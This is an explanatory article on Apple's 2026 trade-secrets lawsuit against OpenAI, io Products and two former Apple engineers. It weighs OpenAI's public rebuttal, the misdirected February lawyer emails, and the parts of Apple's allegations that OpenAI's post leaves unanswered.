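# OpenAI's public response to Apple's trade secrets lawsuit

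## What is the dispute between Apple and OpenAI about?

Apple filed the trade secrets lawsuit *Apple Inc. v. Liu* on 10 July 2026 in the federal district court for Northern California. The defendants are OpenAI; its hardware unit, io Products; and two former Apple employees who now work at OpenAI, Tang Yew Tan and Chang Liu. Apple accuses them of taking confidential information about how it designs and manufactures devices, and of using it to bring OpenAI's first device to market sooner. OpenAI denies this. In a post on its website on 3 August, *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), it called the suit careless and wrote that it neither has nor wants Apple's secrets. Two days later it asked the court to dismiss the case.

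### From partners to rivals

The two companies started out on good terms. According to Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here*, they announced in June 2024 that Apple would bring ChatGPT to the iPhone, iPad and Mac, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came to Apple's headquarters for the announcement. Apple then built the chatbot into Siri, its voice assistant, and Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. That contract was still in force when Apple sued, but Apple states in a footnote to its *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026) that the ChatGPT agreement is not at issue and is unrelated to the alleged theft.

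The rivalry is over hardware. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would buy io Products, a start-up founded the year before, for about $6.5 billion. Its co-founders included Tan and Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief, and the merger closed in July 2025, as MacRumors' *OpenAI Posts Public Rebuttal to Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026) notes. In January 2026 Apple turned to Google for the AI models behind Siri. So by the time of the lawsuit, OpenAI faced competition from Google within Apple's software and was preparing to compete with Apple in devices. OpenAI's first device will probably be a portable, palm-sized gadget for the home, similar to a smart speaker, according to The Irish Times' *Apple targets dozens of OpenAI employees with legal letters* (2026). OpenAI has hired Foxconn, which assembles the iPhone, and two other established Apple suppliers, Luxshare and Goertek, to make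 its hardware.

Tan spent 24 years at Apple, most recently as the vice president in charge of product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch. He is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. Liu was an electrical engineer on the iPhone for eight years and left for OpenAI in January 2026. Yu-Ting "Alyssa" Peng appears throughout the complaint but is not a defendant. She was Liu's colleague at Apple, stayed for some weeks after he left, and joined OpenAI in April. Apple did not sue Altman or Ive. Apple says more than 400 of its former employees work at OpenAI.

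### What Apple alleges

The allegations against Liu are the most detailed. Apple says he kept at least one company laptop when he left on 22 January and did not respond when it tried to arrange an exit interview. Around 9 February, when he was already employed by OpenAI, he found that he could still open Apple's network storage, a cloud repository of engineering files, because of a flaw in Apple's authentication system that the company had not known about. Apple says Liu told Peng that this was "so funny", did not report it, and downloaded dozens of files over several weeks. They included a compilation of more than a thousand pages of technical material and a presentation on how Apple manufactures and tests the main circuit boards in its devices. Apple says it has since fixed the flaw, and that the few other people it affected do not appear to have taken anything.

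Peng was still working at Apple, which alleges that she kept Liu informed about current projects, vendor choices and engineering details. Apple also alleges that Liu advised her on copying files "to avoid trouble with the security team", told her which confidential material to study before her OpenAI interview, and suggested that they talk on the messaging app LINE. OpenAI responded in its post that other Apple employees had asked Liu for help finding files, and it published his messages with them.

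Apple's case against Tan is mostly about job interviews. He allegedly used Apple's internal code names to ask candidates, who still worked at Apple, about its unannounced products. One candidate began taking screenshots and downloading files on a secret project in the hours before an interview in which Tan asked about it. Apple also alleges that Tan told candidates to bring hardware they had worked on, such as batteries and circuit boards, for "show and tell" sessions. At least one candidate was surprised and said he had not known people could take such parts out of the office. Apple alleges that Tan had begun emailing himself information about its suppliers before he left the company.

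Apple attributes these habits to OpenAI as a company as well as to Tan. It says OpenAI's recruiters asked candidates for a "Technical Deep Dive" with slides, and invited them to bring prototypes and computer-aided design files and to explain how they chose components and worked with vendors. OpenAI also allegedly coached people on how to leave Apple, advising them not to name their next employer and to tell OpenAI at once if Apple asked them to sign anything at the exit interview. According to Apple, new hires received an internal Apple document, labeled "Need to Know", on the security checks Apple runs when somebody resigns. OpenAI staff called it "a checklist that Tang put together". The advice covered how to avoid the "dreaded walk out", Apple's practice of removing a departing employee on the spot. Apple objects that anyone who avoids it keeps access to confidential files for another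 two weeks.

The remaining allegations concern suppliers. Apple works with an outside partner on metal finishing, the multi-step treatment that gives its products their look and feel. Their contract bars the partner from doing the same confidential work for others. OpenAI and its associates allegedly led the partner to believe that Apple had given permission, and had it carry out the process for them. They also allegedly approached a second supplier, whose work includes power and batteries, with questions that Apple believes only an insider would know to ask.

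The complaint gives strong evidence of what individuals downloaded, said and asked for, but much less of what OpenAI did with any of it. Most of the evidence comes from Apple's server logs and from messages that people left on Apple laptops, and Apple acknowledges that it has "virtually no visibility" into events inside OpenAI. Apple describes a particular secret process being used for OpenAI's benefit only in the metal-finishing episode, and it gives neither the partner's name nor a date.

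### The legal claims

Apple brings six claims. Four are under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, one each against Liu, Tan, OpenAI and io. JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* explains that the act lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court if the secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. The other two claims are for breach of contract, against Liu and Tan, who both signed Apple's standard confidentiality agreement. The complaint contains no claim under California's trade secrets statute, although some commentary, including the law firm MBHB's analysis *Apple v. OpenAI* (2026), lists one.

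A trade secret can be almost any kind of business or technical information, from a formula to a manufacturing method. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) requires that the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and that it has economic value because others do not generally know it and cannot readily work it out by proper means. Both requirements could cause Apple trouble. Apple describes locked buildings, code names, need-to-know access and annual training, but it also has to explain a login flaw that let a former engineer into its files for weeks. It also defines its secrets so broadly that a defendant can fairly ask exactly what it must not use. Its five categories run from circuit design to supply chain operations, and it claims its knowledge of how all these parts fit together as a secret "in its own right".

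Misappropriation includes acquiring a trade secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that somebody obtained it by improper means. It also includes disclosing or using a secret without consent, either in breach of a duty or after such an acquisition. Improper means include theft, misrepresentation and inducing someone to break a duty of secrecy. Reverse engineering (taking a finished product apart to see how it works) and independent invention are not improper. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that has analysed the complaint, points out that improper acquisition is enough, so Apple need not prove that OpenAI ever used a secret in a product. That helps Apple with the gap in its evidence, especially against Liu. It helps less against OpenAI, because Apple must still connect the company to what its engineer did.

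The contract claims give Apple a fallback. Apple argues that even if a file does not qualify as a trade secret, it is still confidential information under the agreements the two men signed.

Apple asks for a jury trial, damages, repayment of the defendants' gains (or, failing that, a reasonable royalty), extra damages for wilful and malicious conduct, and legal fees. It also wants its property back and preliminary and permanent court orders against any further use of its information. Apple requests only preliminary relief in its claims against Liu, whose employment contract sends disputes to arbitration but allows preliminary orders from a court.

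A motion to dismiss is a defendant's request to end a case early. The judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid legal claim, so a defendant normally can't win by producing evidence that the allegations are false. If the judge denies the motion, that doesn't settle who is right. The case moves on to discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and give testimony.

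A preliminary injunction is a court order that restrains a party while a case is under way. Because it comes before trial, the side requesting it must generally show that it is likely to win and that it will suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, meaning harm that a later award of money could not repair. It must support these claims with evidence, whereas a complaint needs only allegations.

### Hiring people and taking documents

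Some of what Apple complains about may be legal. On the day of the filing, Mark Lemley, a professor at Stanford Law School, said in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that the suit could become "a very big case", but that hiring hundreds of a rival's employees is not illegal in California. If the employees took confidential documents with them and OpenAI is using those documents, he said, "that is a problem for OpenAI". On the exit coaching, he said in Stanford Law School's *Apple-OpenAI dispute puts hiring practices under trade secrets microscope* that advising people on how to leave is not illegal in California either, and may even be good business practice.

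California law strongly favors departing employees. It voids almost all agreements not to join a competitor. Since *Whyte v. Schlage Lock Co.* (2002), an employer cannot block a move merely because the employee will inevitably remember confidential information. The law firm MBHB reads the cases as allowing people to take their skill, judgment and experience to a new job, but not to keep documents, drawings or databases. The firm thinks Apple drafted its complaint with this in mind, which would explain why so much of it is about laptops, downloads and physical parts.

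On that test, the downloads that Apple attributes to Liu matter a lot, the interviews matter less, and the figure of 400 former employees matters little. A recent precedent helps OpenAI. In June 2026, a judge in the same federal district dismissed a suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The judge held that asking candidates about their past work is different from encouraging them to divulge trade secrets. Asking for "Actual parts", if OpenAI's interviewers did so, goes further than asking about past work, though some batteries or circuit boards might not reveal anything secret.

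### Apple's motions of 3 August

Shortly after filing suit, and before OpenAI had formally answered, Apple's lawyers sent individual letters to about a tenth of the 400 former employees, The Irish Times reported. Apple also wrote to OpenAI that it would seek a preliminary injunction unless the company agreed to five things. 9to5Mac's *Apple moves for preliminary injunction in OpenAI trade secrets lawsuit* lists them: stop accessing or using Apple's confidential information, halt any continuing use or disclosure, preserve all evidence, allow forensic inspection of devices and accounts, and search OpenAI's own systems for Apple material. By Apple's account, OpenAI accepted the first three, and the talks broke down over the other two.

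OpenAI's outside lawyer, Patrick Curran, gave the company's side of those talks in a 20 July email that Apple later filed as an exhibit. He objected that Apple wanted hundreds of employees with no alleged link to the case to fill out questionnaires, and that nobody could design a forensic search around a phrase as general as "Apple confidential information". He said Apple first had to identify the secrets it was suing over. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Responds to Apple’s Lawsuit and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which reproduces much of the email, called it a far better response than OpenAI's public post.

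On 3 August Apple filed two motions. The first asked for an injunction to stop OpenAI, Tan and Liu from obtaining, using or disclosing its secrets, preserve evidence, permit forensic inspections and recover any Apple information OpenAI still had. Apple argued that it would otherwise be "irreparably harmed", because each day allowed OpenAI to build stolen knowledge more deeply into its hardware, where it would be harder to remove. OpenAI had reportedly already agreed not to use Apple's information, so much of the practical disagreement was about whether Apple could verify this through inspections.

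In the motion, Apple also argues that OpenAI and its partners should not be allowed to develop or release products that benefit from Apple's secrets. John Gruber (2026), who writes Daring Fireball, thought that press coverage had underplayed this sentence. Lowenstein Sandler had warned in its analysis of the complaint that an injunction, depending on its scope, could force OpenAI to pause, rework or abandon parts of its hardware programme.

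Apple was more precise about Liu than it had been in July. It acknowledged that he had at first seemed cooperative, had helped to return Apple files from his personal iCloud account and had answered former colleagues' questions. But it said the downloads central to the motion happened repeatedly between February and April and came from a different system, which an outside cloud storage company runs for Apple.

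Apple's second motion asked for expedited discovery, which would provide documents and testimony earlier than the usual timetable allows. Apple wanted to question Liu, Tan, Peng and one unnamed OpenAI employee, also formerly of Apple, under oath. JURIST's *Apple files motion for preliminary injunction against OpenAI in trade secrets case* quotes Apple's three reasons: to learn how far the misappropriation went, to adjust its requests as facts emerged, and to give the court a fuller record for any order. The court set a hearing on the injunction for 1 October.

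Apple widened its accusations in the discovery motion, saying it had reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information when they left for OpenAI. It called this "misappropriation at the organizational level", according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. ICT Business' *Apple Escalated Lawsuit Against OpenAI* gives some of Apple's examples. One former employee met Liu and Peng before Peng's OpenAI interview and discussed unannounced Apple products with them. Another took screenshots of confidential documents about an unannounced product before their own interview. After Apple sued, several former employees now at OpenAI got in touch to return Apple devices they still had. That last example supports Apple's complaint that people were leaving with its equipment, but it is weak evidence of a scheme, since they may simply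 have forgotten to return the devices and they came forward themselves.

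## What did OpenAI say in its public response, and when?

OpenAI first responded on 10 July, the day Apple sued, in a two-sentence statement on X by its spokesman Drew Pusateri. He wrote that the company had "no interest in other companies' trade secrets" and remained focused on building innovative technology, 9to5Mac reported. He did not mention any of the specific downloads, messages or interview requests that Apple had described, and his statement did not rule out that OpenAI had some of Apple's trade secrets.

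OpenAI gave Bloomberg a second statement a few days later. In it, as quoted by MacRumors' *OpenAI* (2026) on 14 July, the company said it took the allegations seriously but was "not aware of any evidence that this complaint has merit". It added that it believed in fair competition and in letting people work wherever they choose. KNTS, in *OpenAI says it has seen no evidence Apple’s lawsuit has merit*, thought this firmer than Pusateri's reply, but pointed out that it explained none of the files, devices or interview practices in the complaint. The statement also covers only what OpenAI knew, so it could be true even if an employee had Apple's files, as long as nobody had told the people who drafted it.

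OpenAI's July response was typical of a company that has just been sued, but its post of 3 August is far more combative. The post is a little over 400 words long, in six paragraphs, and names no author. In it, OpenAI accuses Apple of hiding facts and of trying hard to "spin" the sequence of events, and tells readers they can "just read the emails for yourself". OpenAI leaves out the argument about people's freedom to change jobs, which had looked like the start of its public defense. It returned to that argument in another form two days later, when it argued in court, according to Axios, that the suit was really about Apple's struggle to retain engineers and keep pace in AI.

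Raconteur described OpenAI's shift from "clipped one-line denials to a document-backed post", and said such public combat is rare in corporate lawsuits. Below its statement, OpenAI published text messages between Liu and Apple employees, dated 22 January to 5 March, after redacting the employees' names and Apple's technical information. It also published five emails from 23 to 25 February among Gabriel Gross, Apple's outside lawyer; Che Chang, OpenAI's general counsel; and a member of Apple's legal staff.

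### Timing

Much of OpenAI's post makes sense only as a reply to the injunction motion Apple had filed that same day. According to the Washington Examiner's *Apple admits to accidentally emailing wrong person at OpenAI* (2026), Apple explained a mix-up over the February emails in the motion earlier on Monday, and OpenAI published its post late that day. OpenAI presented passages from the motion as retreats from the July complaint, writing that Apple "now" admits that its lawyers emailed the wrong person, "now" concedes that a conversation never happened, and "only now" admits that its employees asked Liu for help.

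OpenAI's lawyer Patrick Curran had given Apple some warning in an email of 20 July, which Daring Fireball reproduced. He wrote that OpenAI was ready to oppose any injunction motion and "tell the world what really happened here". Apple filed the motion two weeks later, and OpenAI published the post within hours.

The post had no legal standing. Fortune (2026) described it as an effort to publicly point out flaws in Apple's accusations, and potentially to win over public opinion. Axios' *OpenAI moves to dismiss Apple's trade secret lawsuit* (2026) reported that OpenAI made its first major court filing on Wednesday 5 August, asking the judge to dismiss the case. On 6 August, OpenAI added a line to the post linking to the motion.

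OpenAI published the post two days before it filed the motion to dismiss. The motion challenged Apple's complaint of 10 July, while the post also answered Apple's injunction request. OpenAI did not yet have to respond formally to that request. MacRumors' *OpenAI Asks Judge to Dismiss Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026) gave the deadline as 17 August, but Axios reported OpenAI's formal opposition at the end of the month.

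### The claims and their support

OpenAI's response opens by calling Apple "one of the greatest companies of all time", known for obsessing over details, and says its "careless, aggressive and oddly personal" lawsuit does not live up to that reputation. In the next two paragraphs, OpenAI argues that Apple was careless in both its correspondence and its investigation. It says Apple's outside lawyer confused two people named Chang and Wang, and thanked OpenAI's general counsel for a phone call that never happened. It also says the complaint that came out of Apple's investigation accuses Liu of taking files but does not mention that his former colleagues had been asking him for help.

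These mistakes and omissions are awkward for a company with Apple's reputation, but they have little bearing on whether Liu downloaded the files or Tan asked candidates to bring parts. OpenAI does not explain what it meant by "oddly personal." It may have been referring to Apple suing two individuals and quoting private messages at length.

The table sets out the main claims in the rest of the post.

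| Subject | What OpenAI asserts | What it is answering | Support published with the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact in February | Apple's lawyers emailed the wrong person, never raised the specific allegations, and then went quiet for five months | The complaint: Apple wrote in February and OpenAI never responded | Five emails, without the letter attached to the first |
| Liu's access | Apple employees contacted him and asked for his help in finding the information | The complaint: he downloaded dozens of confidential files after leaving | Text messages from 22 January to 5 March |
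| Access after people leave | Leftover access is a common problem at Apple and is Apple's own fault | The complaint: Liu exploited a rare, previously unknown bug | Nothing to show that it is common; the messages illustrate one case |
| Tan's instructions | He has always told his team not to want or use other companies' confidential information | The complaint: he asked candidates about secret projects and told them to bring parts | None |
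| Offer to resolve the matter | OpenAI took the allegations seriously and offered to work with Apple | Apple's account, in its motion, of failed talks | None |
| Need for an injunction | The request is based on false information, and OpenAI has none of Apple's trade secrets | The injunction motion | None |

OpenAI's documents therefore concern only the February correspondence and Liu. For everything else, readers have its word.

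The paragraph on February is the longest and best documented in the post. The emails confirm that Gross sent one message to the wrong man and that the phone call never took place. OpenAI's description of Apple's position is less reliable. It writes that Apple "claimed" to have had a discussion with OpenAI's general counsel, but the complaint's one short paragraph on February contains no such claim. The claim comes from the misdirected email, and Gross had explained the error to Che Chang by the following morning. Whether Apple raised its concerns at that time depends largely on the contents of the letter Gross attached, but OpenAI published only the file name.

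The messages support OpenAI's literal claim that former colleagues asked Liu for help and he gave it, but they may not explain the downloads. Apple says those came from a different storage system, and Daring Fireball notes that Apple dates the last of them to 27 April, more than seven weeks after the final published message.

OpenAI then turns to "residual access", which SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI publicly pushes back against Apple lawsuit after new filing* (2026) explains as permissions that a company accidentally leaves active. According to OpenAI, this is common at Apple, and even conscientious employees can leave with access to files they don't want or don't know about. That may well be true of many former Apple employees, but it doesn't fit Apple's complaint, which alleges that Liu discovered the access, joked about it to Peng and then used it.

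Apple's claim that the flaw is rare and OpenAI's claim that the problem is common could both be right, since they seem to concern different systems. Apple's bug affected its network storage. In its motion to dismiss, MacRumors reported, OpenAI blamed Apple for letting staff use personal iCloud accounts for work. In one example from the published messages, an Apple employee was still copying work files from Liu's iCloud account, with his permission, after Liu's last day, and didn't sign out until the end of January. One case can't establish how common the practice is, and OpenAI offered no figures or other cases.

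OpenAI published no document to support the claim that Tan "has always been clear with the team" that OpenAI does not want, and must not use, confidential information from other companies. It adds that he worked at Apple for more than 24 years and was widely known there as an innovative leader, which amounts to a character reference. In the complaint, Apple (2026) states that it has seen no evidence that OpenAI or Tan "meaningfully tried to prevent" disclosures when candidates brought parts to interviews. A dated email from Tan telling his interviewers to keep such material out of the room would have answered this directly, but OpenAI didn't publish one. A general instruction would not settle the matter either, since a manager can tell his staff not to use a rival's secrets and still ask a candidate to bring in a circuit board.

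The post also gives no evidence of the offer to resolve the dispute, but Apple put some on the public record. In his 20 July email, Curran told Apple's lawyers that OpenAI "would like to resolve this amicably" and preferred to deal with any legitimate concerns "quickly and collaboratively". Apple also says that OpenAI accepted three of its five conditions for not seeking an injunction. So OpenAI did make some kind of offer, but it was limited. Curran wrote in the same email that the case "lacks merit", and the two sides never agreed on inspections or searches.

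In the same paragraph, OpenAI dismisses Apple's "vague accusations about other former employees" and predicts that Apple will keep making them. The accusations concern 11 additional people Apple had brought up that day. The word "vague" is partly fair. According to MacRumors' summary, Apple said these people may have been witnesses "or otherwise involved", which could mean almost anything. But Apple also gave some specific examples, such as the person who took screenshots of confidential documents before an interview, and OpenAI didn't respond to any of them.

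The most important sentence is in the last paragraph, where OpenAI writes that an injunction is unnecessary "because we do not have, nor want, any of their trade secrets". Daring Fireball noted that this goes much further than the company's July statement, which said only that it had no interest in them. The new wording is a factual claim about what is on the devices and accounts of a company that, by Apple's count, employs more than 400 former Apple employees. Evidence could disprove this claim, but could hardly have disproved "no interest". OpenAI mentions no search or internal review that would support the claim, and a search of its systems for Apple material was one of the two conditions over which the talks had failed.

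9to5Mac reported from Apple's motion that OpenAI had already agreed not to use Apple's confidential information. Oddly, OpenAI did not mention this in its response, though it would have been a better argument that a court order was "completely unnecessary" than a bare denial. Apple would have replied that it had no way to check whether OpenAI was keeping the agreement.

### Allegations the post leaves unanswered

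OpenAI's post does not contain the words "interview" or "supplier", though those two subjects make up most of Apple's case against OpenAI as a company, as opposed to its case against Liu. Heisler (2026), in *OpenAI Fires Back At Apple Over Trade Secret Lawsuit*, thought the company seemed more concerned with saving face than with the more serious claims. Leaving these subjects out of a blog post is not an admission, and a defendant may have good reasons to save its answers for court, but anyone who read only the post would have a poor idea of what Apple was alleging.

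Apple quotes messages in which Tan tells an interview candidate to "bring some parts" she had worked on and suggests that it would be good to show them to other interviewers. Apple says other candidates were asked for housings and back glass in different colors. OpenAI's post does not address these messages or Tan's alleged use of Apple's code names. OpenAI denied in general terms that Tan wanted anybody's secrets, but did not say whether he had asked for the parts. SiliconANGLE therefore overstated the response when it reported that OpenAI "pushed back" in the post against the claim about parts.

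The post is also silent on these points in the complaint:

- Liu allegedly kept an Apple laptop. Within hours of leaving, he told Peng "I still have another computer", on which he planned to look at Apple information.
- He allegedly used Peng's work computer while she was at Apple and he was at OpenAI. OpenAI's text does not mention Peng at all, so it is also silent on the project updates she allegedly gave him.
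- He allegedly coached Peng for her OpenAI interview, telling her that another candidate had "fumbled" Tan's questions about a secret product.
- In the months before he left Apple, Tan allegedly met OpenAI or its collaborators and discussed meetings with a key Apple supplier, besides emailing himself supplier information.
- OpenAI staff allegedly gave new hires Apple's "Need to Know" document on departures, and coached them on how to leave.
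- Other departing employees allegedly sent engineering data, manufacturing documents and AI-related material to their personal email accounts, at OpenAI's instruction or for its benefit.

By 5 August, OpenAI had responded in court to at least two of these points, which its 3 August post had not answered. Its motion to dismiss defended Tan's interviews as normal recruiting practice for the industry, according to MacRumors. 9to5Mac reported that OpenAI said Tan had kept the "Need to Know" document to help new hires comply with Apple's security procedures.

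The supplier allegations are the most serious omission. Liu's downloads and the interviews mainly concern how people obtained information, while the metal-finishing episode concerns OpenAI's use of it. Apple alleges that OpenAI and its associates misled one of Apple's partners and that OpenAI received finished products as a result. Liu's messages with his old colleagues and the misdirected email are unrelated to this episode. At most, OpenAI's post answers the allegation with a general statement that the company has none of Apple's trade secrets.

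## Did Apple's lawyers raise the matter with OpenAI before suing?

Yes, Apple's lawyers raised the matter, at least in general terms. On 23 February 2026, four and a half months before the lawsuit, Apple's outside lawyer Gabriel Gross emailed OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, about former Apple employees who were keeping confidential information. Minutes later he sent Chang another email meant for someone else, and contact between them never recovered. OpenAI bases much of its account of February on that misdirected email. But it has not shown that Gross's first email failed to reach Chang, and its spokesman has said that Chang did not reply to Gross.

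### The emails of 23 to 25 February

The email exchange that OpenAI published begins at 5:53 pm on a Monday, when Gross, a partner at the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges, asked "Mr. Chang" to read an attached letter and say when he was free to discuss it. The subject line was "Former Apple Employees at OpenAI Retaining Non-public, Confidential, and Proprietary Information".

At 6:06 pm Gross wrote to Chang again, thanking him "for your phone call just now" and for offering to cooperate so quickly, although Chang had never spoken to Gross. Gross said he would be in touch after speaking with Apple. He also said he was resending his letter because he had forgotten three attachments.

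At 8:04 pm Chang wrote to two of Apple's in-house lawyers, under the same subject line. He said "this guy from Weil" was lying about a phone call. He asked whether Gross really represented Apple and, if so, whether Apple had another lawyer he could deal with. He did not mention the former employees or the information they had supposedly kept. Apple declined to replace Gross, according to an NBC News report quoted in Daring Fireball's *Lawyer for Apple Mixed Up Two OpenAI Employees’ Names* (2026).

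Gross apologized to Chang and explained the mistake at 11:22 the next morning. On Monday he had also emailed a Mr. Wang, "one of the former Apple employees at issue", who had promptly phoned him and offered to cooperate. Gross had meant to email Wang again but accidentally replied to his email chain with Chang. At 8:45 pm on Wednesday 25 February, one of Apple's in-house lawyers confirmed to Chang that Weil was acting for Apple "on this matter" and invited him to send the firm any further questions.

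That is the last email OpenAI published. The company says it has no record of hearing from Apple's lawyers again until the day Apple sued, according to 9to5Mac's *How an email mistake derailed talks between Apple and OpenAI*.

Che Chang, the general counsel, should not be confused with Chang Liu, the engineer whom Apple later sued and who has no part in this correspondence. Apple did not sue Wang.

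Chang's first reaction was reasonable, since a stranger had thanked him for a conversation that never took place. The technology writer Siegler, in *OpenAI Shows Some Receipts*, suggests Chang may have suspected phishing. Siegler also wonders whether Chang made so much of the mistake because it might be useful in a later legal fight. He offers no evidence, and an irritated email sent within two hours doesn't look like long-term planning. But by Wednesday night Chang knew that Gross was genuine and how the mistake had happened, and he still hadn't answered the request from Apple's lawyer to discuss former employees and confidential information.

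### Apple's errors and its correction

Apple describes the February contact in one paragraph of its complaint. It says it wrote to OpenAI early in its investigation to raise concerns that Apple's confidential information could be reaching OpenAI's business. Apple says it asked OpenAI to discuss its precautions, investigate, and fix any problems. "OpenAI never responded", according to Apple, which says it therefore had to investigate further.

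Apple's account left out that Chang had responded the same evening, although to different lawyers and only to question whether Gross was genuine. It also omitted Apple's own lawyer's blunder, which had plainly angered the person at OpenAI Apple most needed to talk to. Apple must have known about the episode, because Gross is the first lawyer named on the complaint. Within days of the filing, NBC News had seen the emails and reported that Apple's version was "not the full story".

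In *Apple's Email Found OpenAI Well*, the technology writer Siegler thought OpenAI had probably passed them on. He found it strange that Apple had denied receiving any response, but expected Apple to argue that OpenAI had never responded to the actual issue.

Apple took roughly that position in its 3 August motion for an injunction. It acknowledged that Gross had "mistakenly sent a second email" to Chang and that OpenAI had "directly emailed internal Apple contacts" to check who he was, the Washington Examiner reported. But it maintained that OpenAI had answered none of Gross's three emails and had again stopped responding after Apple confirmed who he was. The motion includes the full text of the misdirected email and the apology, according to Daring Fireball.

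Apple has conceded that one email went to the wrong man, which means Chang never had the phone call Gross thanked him for. Apple had claimed that OpenAI never responded, but now claims only that OpenAI never responded to Gross. It has not conceded that the original warning went to the wrong person, or that OpenAI ever engaged with its concerns.

OpenAI writes that Apple admitted the error "only after we brought this to their attention". That is hard to reconcile with Gross's apology, which Chang received by the next morning. Chang's complaint to the in-house lawyers may have prompted the apology, but Gross did not mention the complaint and wrote only of the confusion his email had "likely caused". OpenAI's remark is fairer as a criticism of the lawsuit, since Apple told the court about the mistake only after the emails had reached the press.

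OpenAI also has some grounds for saying that Gross confused two surnames. Gross said he had replied in the wrong email chain, but he also opened the email with "Dear Mr. Chang", so if he was thinking of Wang, he got the name wrong too.

### How OpenAI reads the emails

OpenAI's summary, that Apple's lawyers "emailed the wrong person", is true of the 6:06 pm email. But someone who reads only that summary will probably conclude that Apple's warning never reached the right person, which is why Daring Fireball criticized the wording. SiliconANGLE gave much the same impression by reporting that Apple had blamed a lack of response for the lawsuit and had since acknowledged emailing the wrong employee.

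Gross's explanation suggests otherwise. He told Chang he was following up on "my email and letter from yesterday", and said only the later email had gone to him by mistake. A company's general counsel is also the obvious person to receive such a letter.

The attachments to the 5:53 pm email are harder to explain. Beneath it, OpenAI lists a letter with Wang's surname in its file name, along with three exhibits. Siegler guesses that Gross was writing to Chang about Wang's case and enclosed a copy of the letter he had sent to Wang. But the list also matches what Gross said he was sending at 6:06 pm, when he thought he was writing to Wang. He said that email contained a letter, this time with the three attachments he had forgotten. OpenAI may have printed the list under the wrong email. If so, the letter Gross meant for Chang does not appear in the published record, even by name.

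Apple says it asked OpenAI to discuss its precautions and investigate. The text of the emails contains no such request, and Apple is unlikely to have made it in a letter to a single employee. A separate letter from Gross to Chang could support Apple's claim. But if Chang received only a copy of Wang's letter, Apple would have difficulty defending its description of the request.

OpenAI's use of the phrase "resolving any issues" is misleading. Its post says Apple "in fact told us that they were" doing this, but Gross had written that Wang "offered to cooperate with Apple in resolving any issues". This was one man's offer of help, made the previous day. Gross did not say that Apple had settled anything or was dropping its concerns. He also called Wang "one of" the employees at issue, and his original subject line referred to employees in the plural, so Apple's questions about the others would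 have remained even if Wang had returned every file that same night.

OpenAI's explanation for Chang's silence is based on the same phrase. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told NBC News that Chang did not respond because he took Gross's explanation to mean the issue was resolved. "That makes no sense", Daring Fireball wrote in July. The reading is strained, especially for a lawyer, but Apple's conduct gives it a little support. Gross did not repeat his request for a conversation when he apologized, and Apple then dropped the subject for months, which companies don't usually do with an urgent problem.

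According to Fortune, OpenAI argued in August that the emails show it did respond to Apple. Both of OpenAI's statements can be true, since Chang wrote to Apple's in-house lawyers but not to Gross. However, he wrote only to ask about Gross, so the response OpenAI cites contained nothing about Apple's concerns.

OpenAI's lawyers returned to the episode in their motion to dismiss. According to MacRumors's summary, they disputed both that OpenAI never responded and that the two sides had discussed the matter with its general counsel. Apple's complaint alleges only that OpenAI never responded, and Apple could hardly have alleged both, since a discussion would have been a response.

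### The specific allegations

OpenAI's claim that Apple did not raise "the specific allegations in this lawsuit" in February is better supported. In the published emails, Gross names no former employee except Wang, and he does not mention Liu, Tan, job interviews or suppliers. Apple could not have raised some of the allegations then because the events had not yet happened. It dates Liu's last download to 27 April, and Peng was still on its staff in February. In its complaint, Apple says only that it raised a general concern at an early stage of an investigation, which is consistent with the subject line of Gross's first email.

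A better question for Apple is why it did not write to OpenAI again after learning more. OpenAI says Apple was silent for "five months". The gap was closer to four and a half, but Apple does seem to have been silent. It had good reason to cite any later letter or call in its August motion, yet in the passage the Washington Examiner quotes, it says only that it continued its investigation "without a response". Siegler thought it odd for Apple to present the February exchange as the background to its lawsuit when Wang, whom Gross was writing about, is not a defendant.

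Apple may have kept quiet to avoid alerting the suspects before it had secured the evidence, though it is not known to have given this reason. The gap is still awkward for its injunction request, in which Apple argues that every passing day does it more harm.

### Why prior notice matters

OpenAI calls the lawsuit careless and says it would have been "happy to clarify all of this" if Apple had come to it first. Judging by the emails, Apple's lawyer probably asked for a phone call and Chang never took him up on it. If so, OpenAI's criticism is much weaker than if Apple had sued without warning over a misunderstanding that a call could have cleared up. But Apple damaged its position by sending a confused email and then leaving it out of the complaint.

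Earlier talks might not have prevented the lawsuit, since the two sides' talks in July broke down. In the email that Daring Fireball reproduced, OpenAI's outside lawyer, Patrick Curran, complained that Apple wanted witnesses to testify but was "unable to identify" them. That is one side's account, but if it is accurate, it is better evidence of carelessness than a misaddressed thank-you note.

Whether Apple's lawyers raised the matter with OpenAI before suing does not show whether anybody took Apple's secrets, because a company may give no warning about a real theft or may warn about one that never happened.

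The February letter could still matter in court, because OpenAI's liability may depend on what it had reason to know. A warning to its general counsel would make it harder for OpenAI to claim it didn't know about anything that happened afterward. But if the letter and its exhibits dealt only with Wang's files, they would have given OpenAI little reason to suspect Liu.

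## Do the published messages explain Chang Liu's access to Apple files?

The published messages explain only a small part of Liu's access. They show that Liu helped a former colleague recover work files from his personal iCloud account and answered some technical questions after he left. Apple doesn't dispute either point. Its case against him is about downloads from a different storage system, some made long after the last published message. It also relies on things he allegedly told his former colleague Alyssa Peng, and OpenAI published none of the conversations with her that Apple quotes.

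### The access Apple describes

Apple alleges in its complaint that Liu reached its files in several ways after he resigned. He had previously logged in to Apple's network on the laptop he allegedly kept. Apple says that when he told Peng he still had another computer, he was planning to use it to look at confidential information and discuss it with her that evening. But Apple quotes only five words of the message, so its account of the plan is a paraphrase. Apple also alleges that within weeks of leaving, Liu used Peng's work computer, which still had access to the network.

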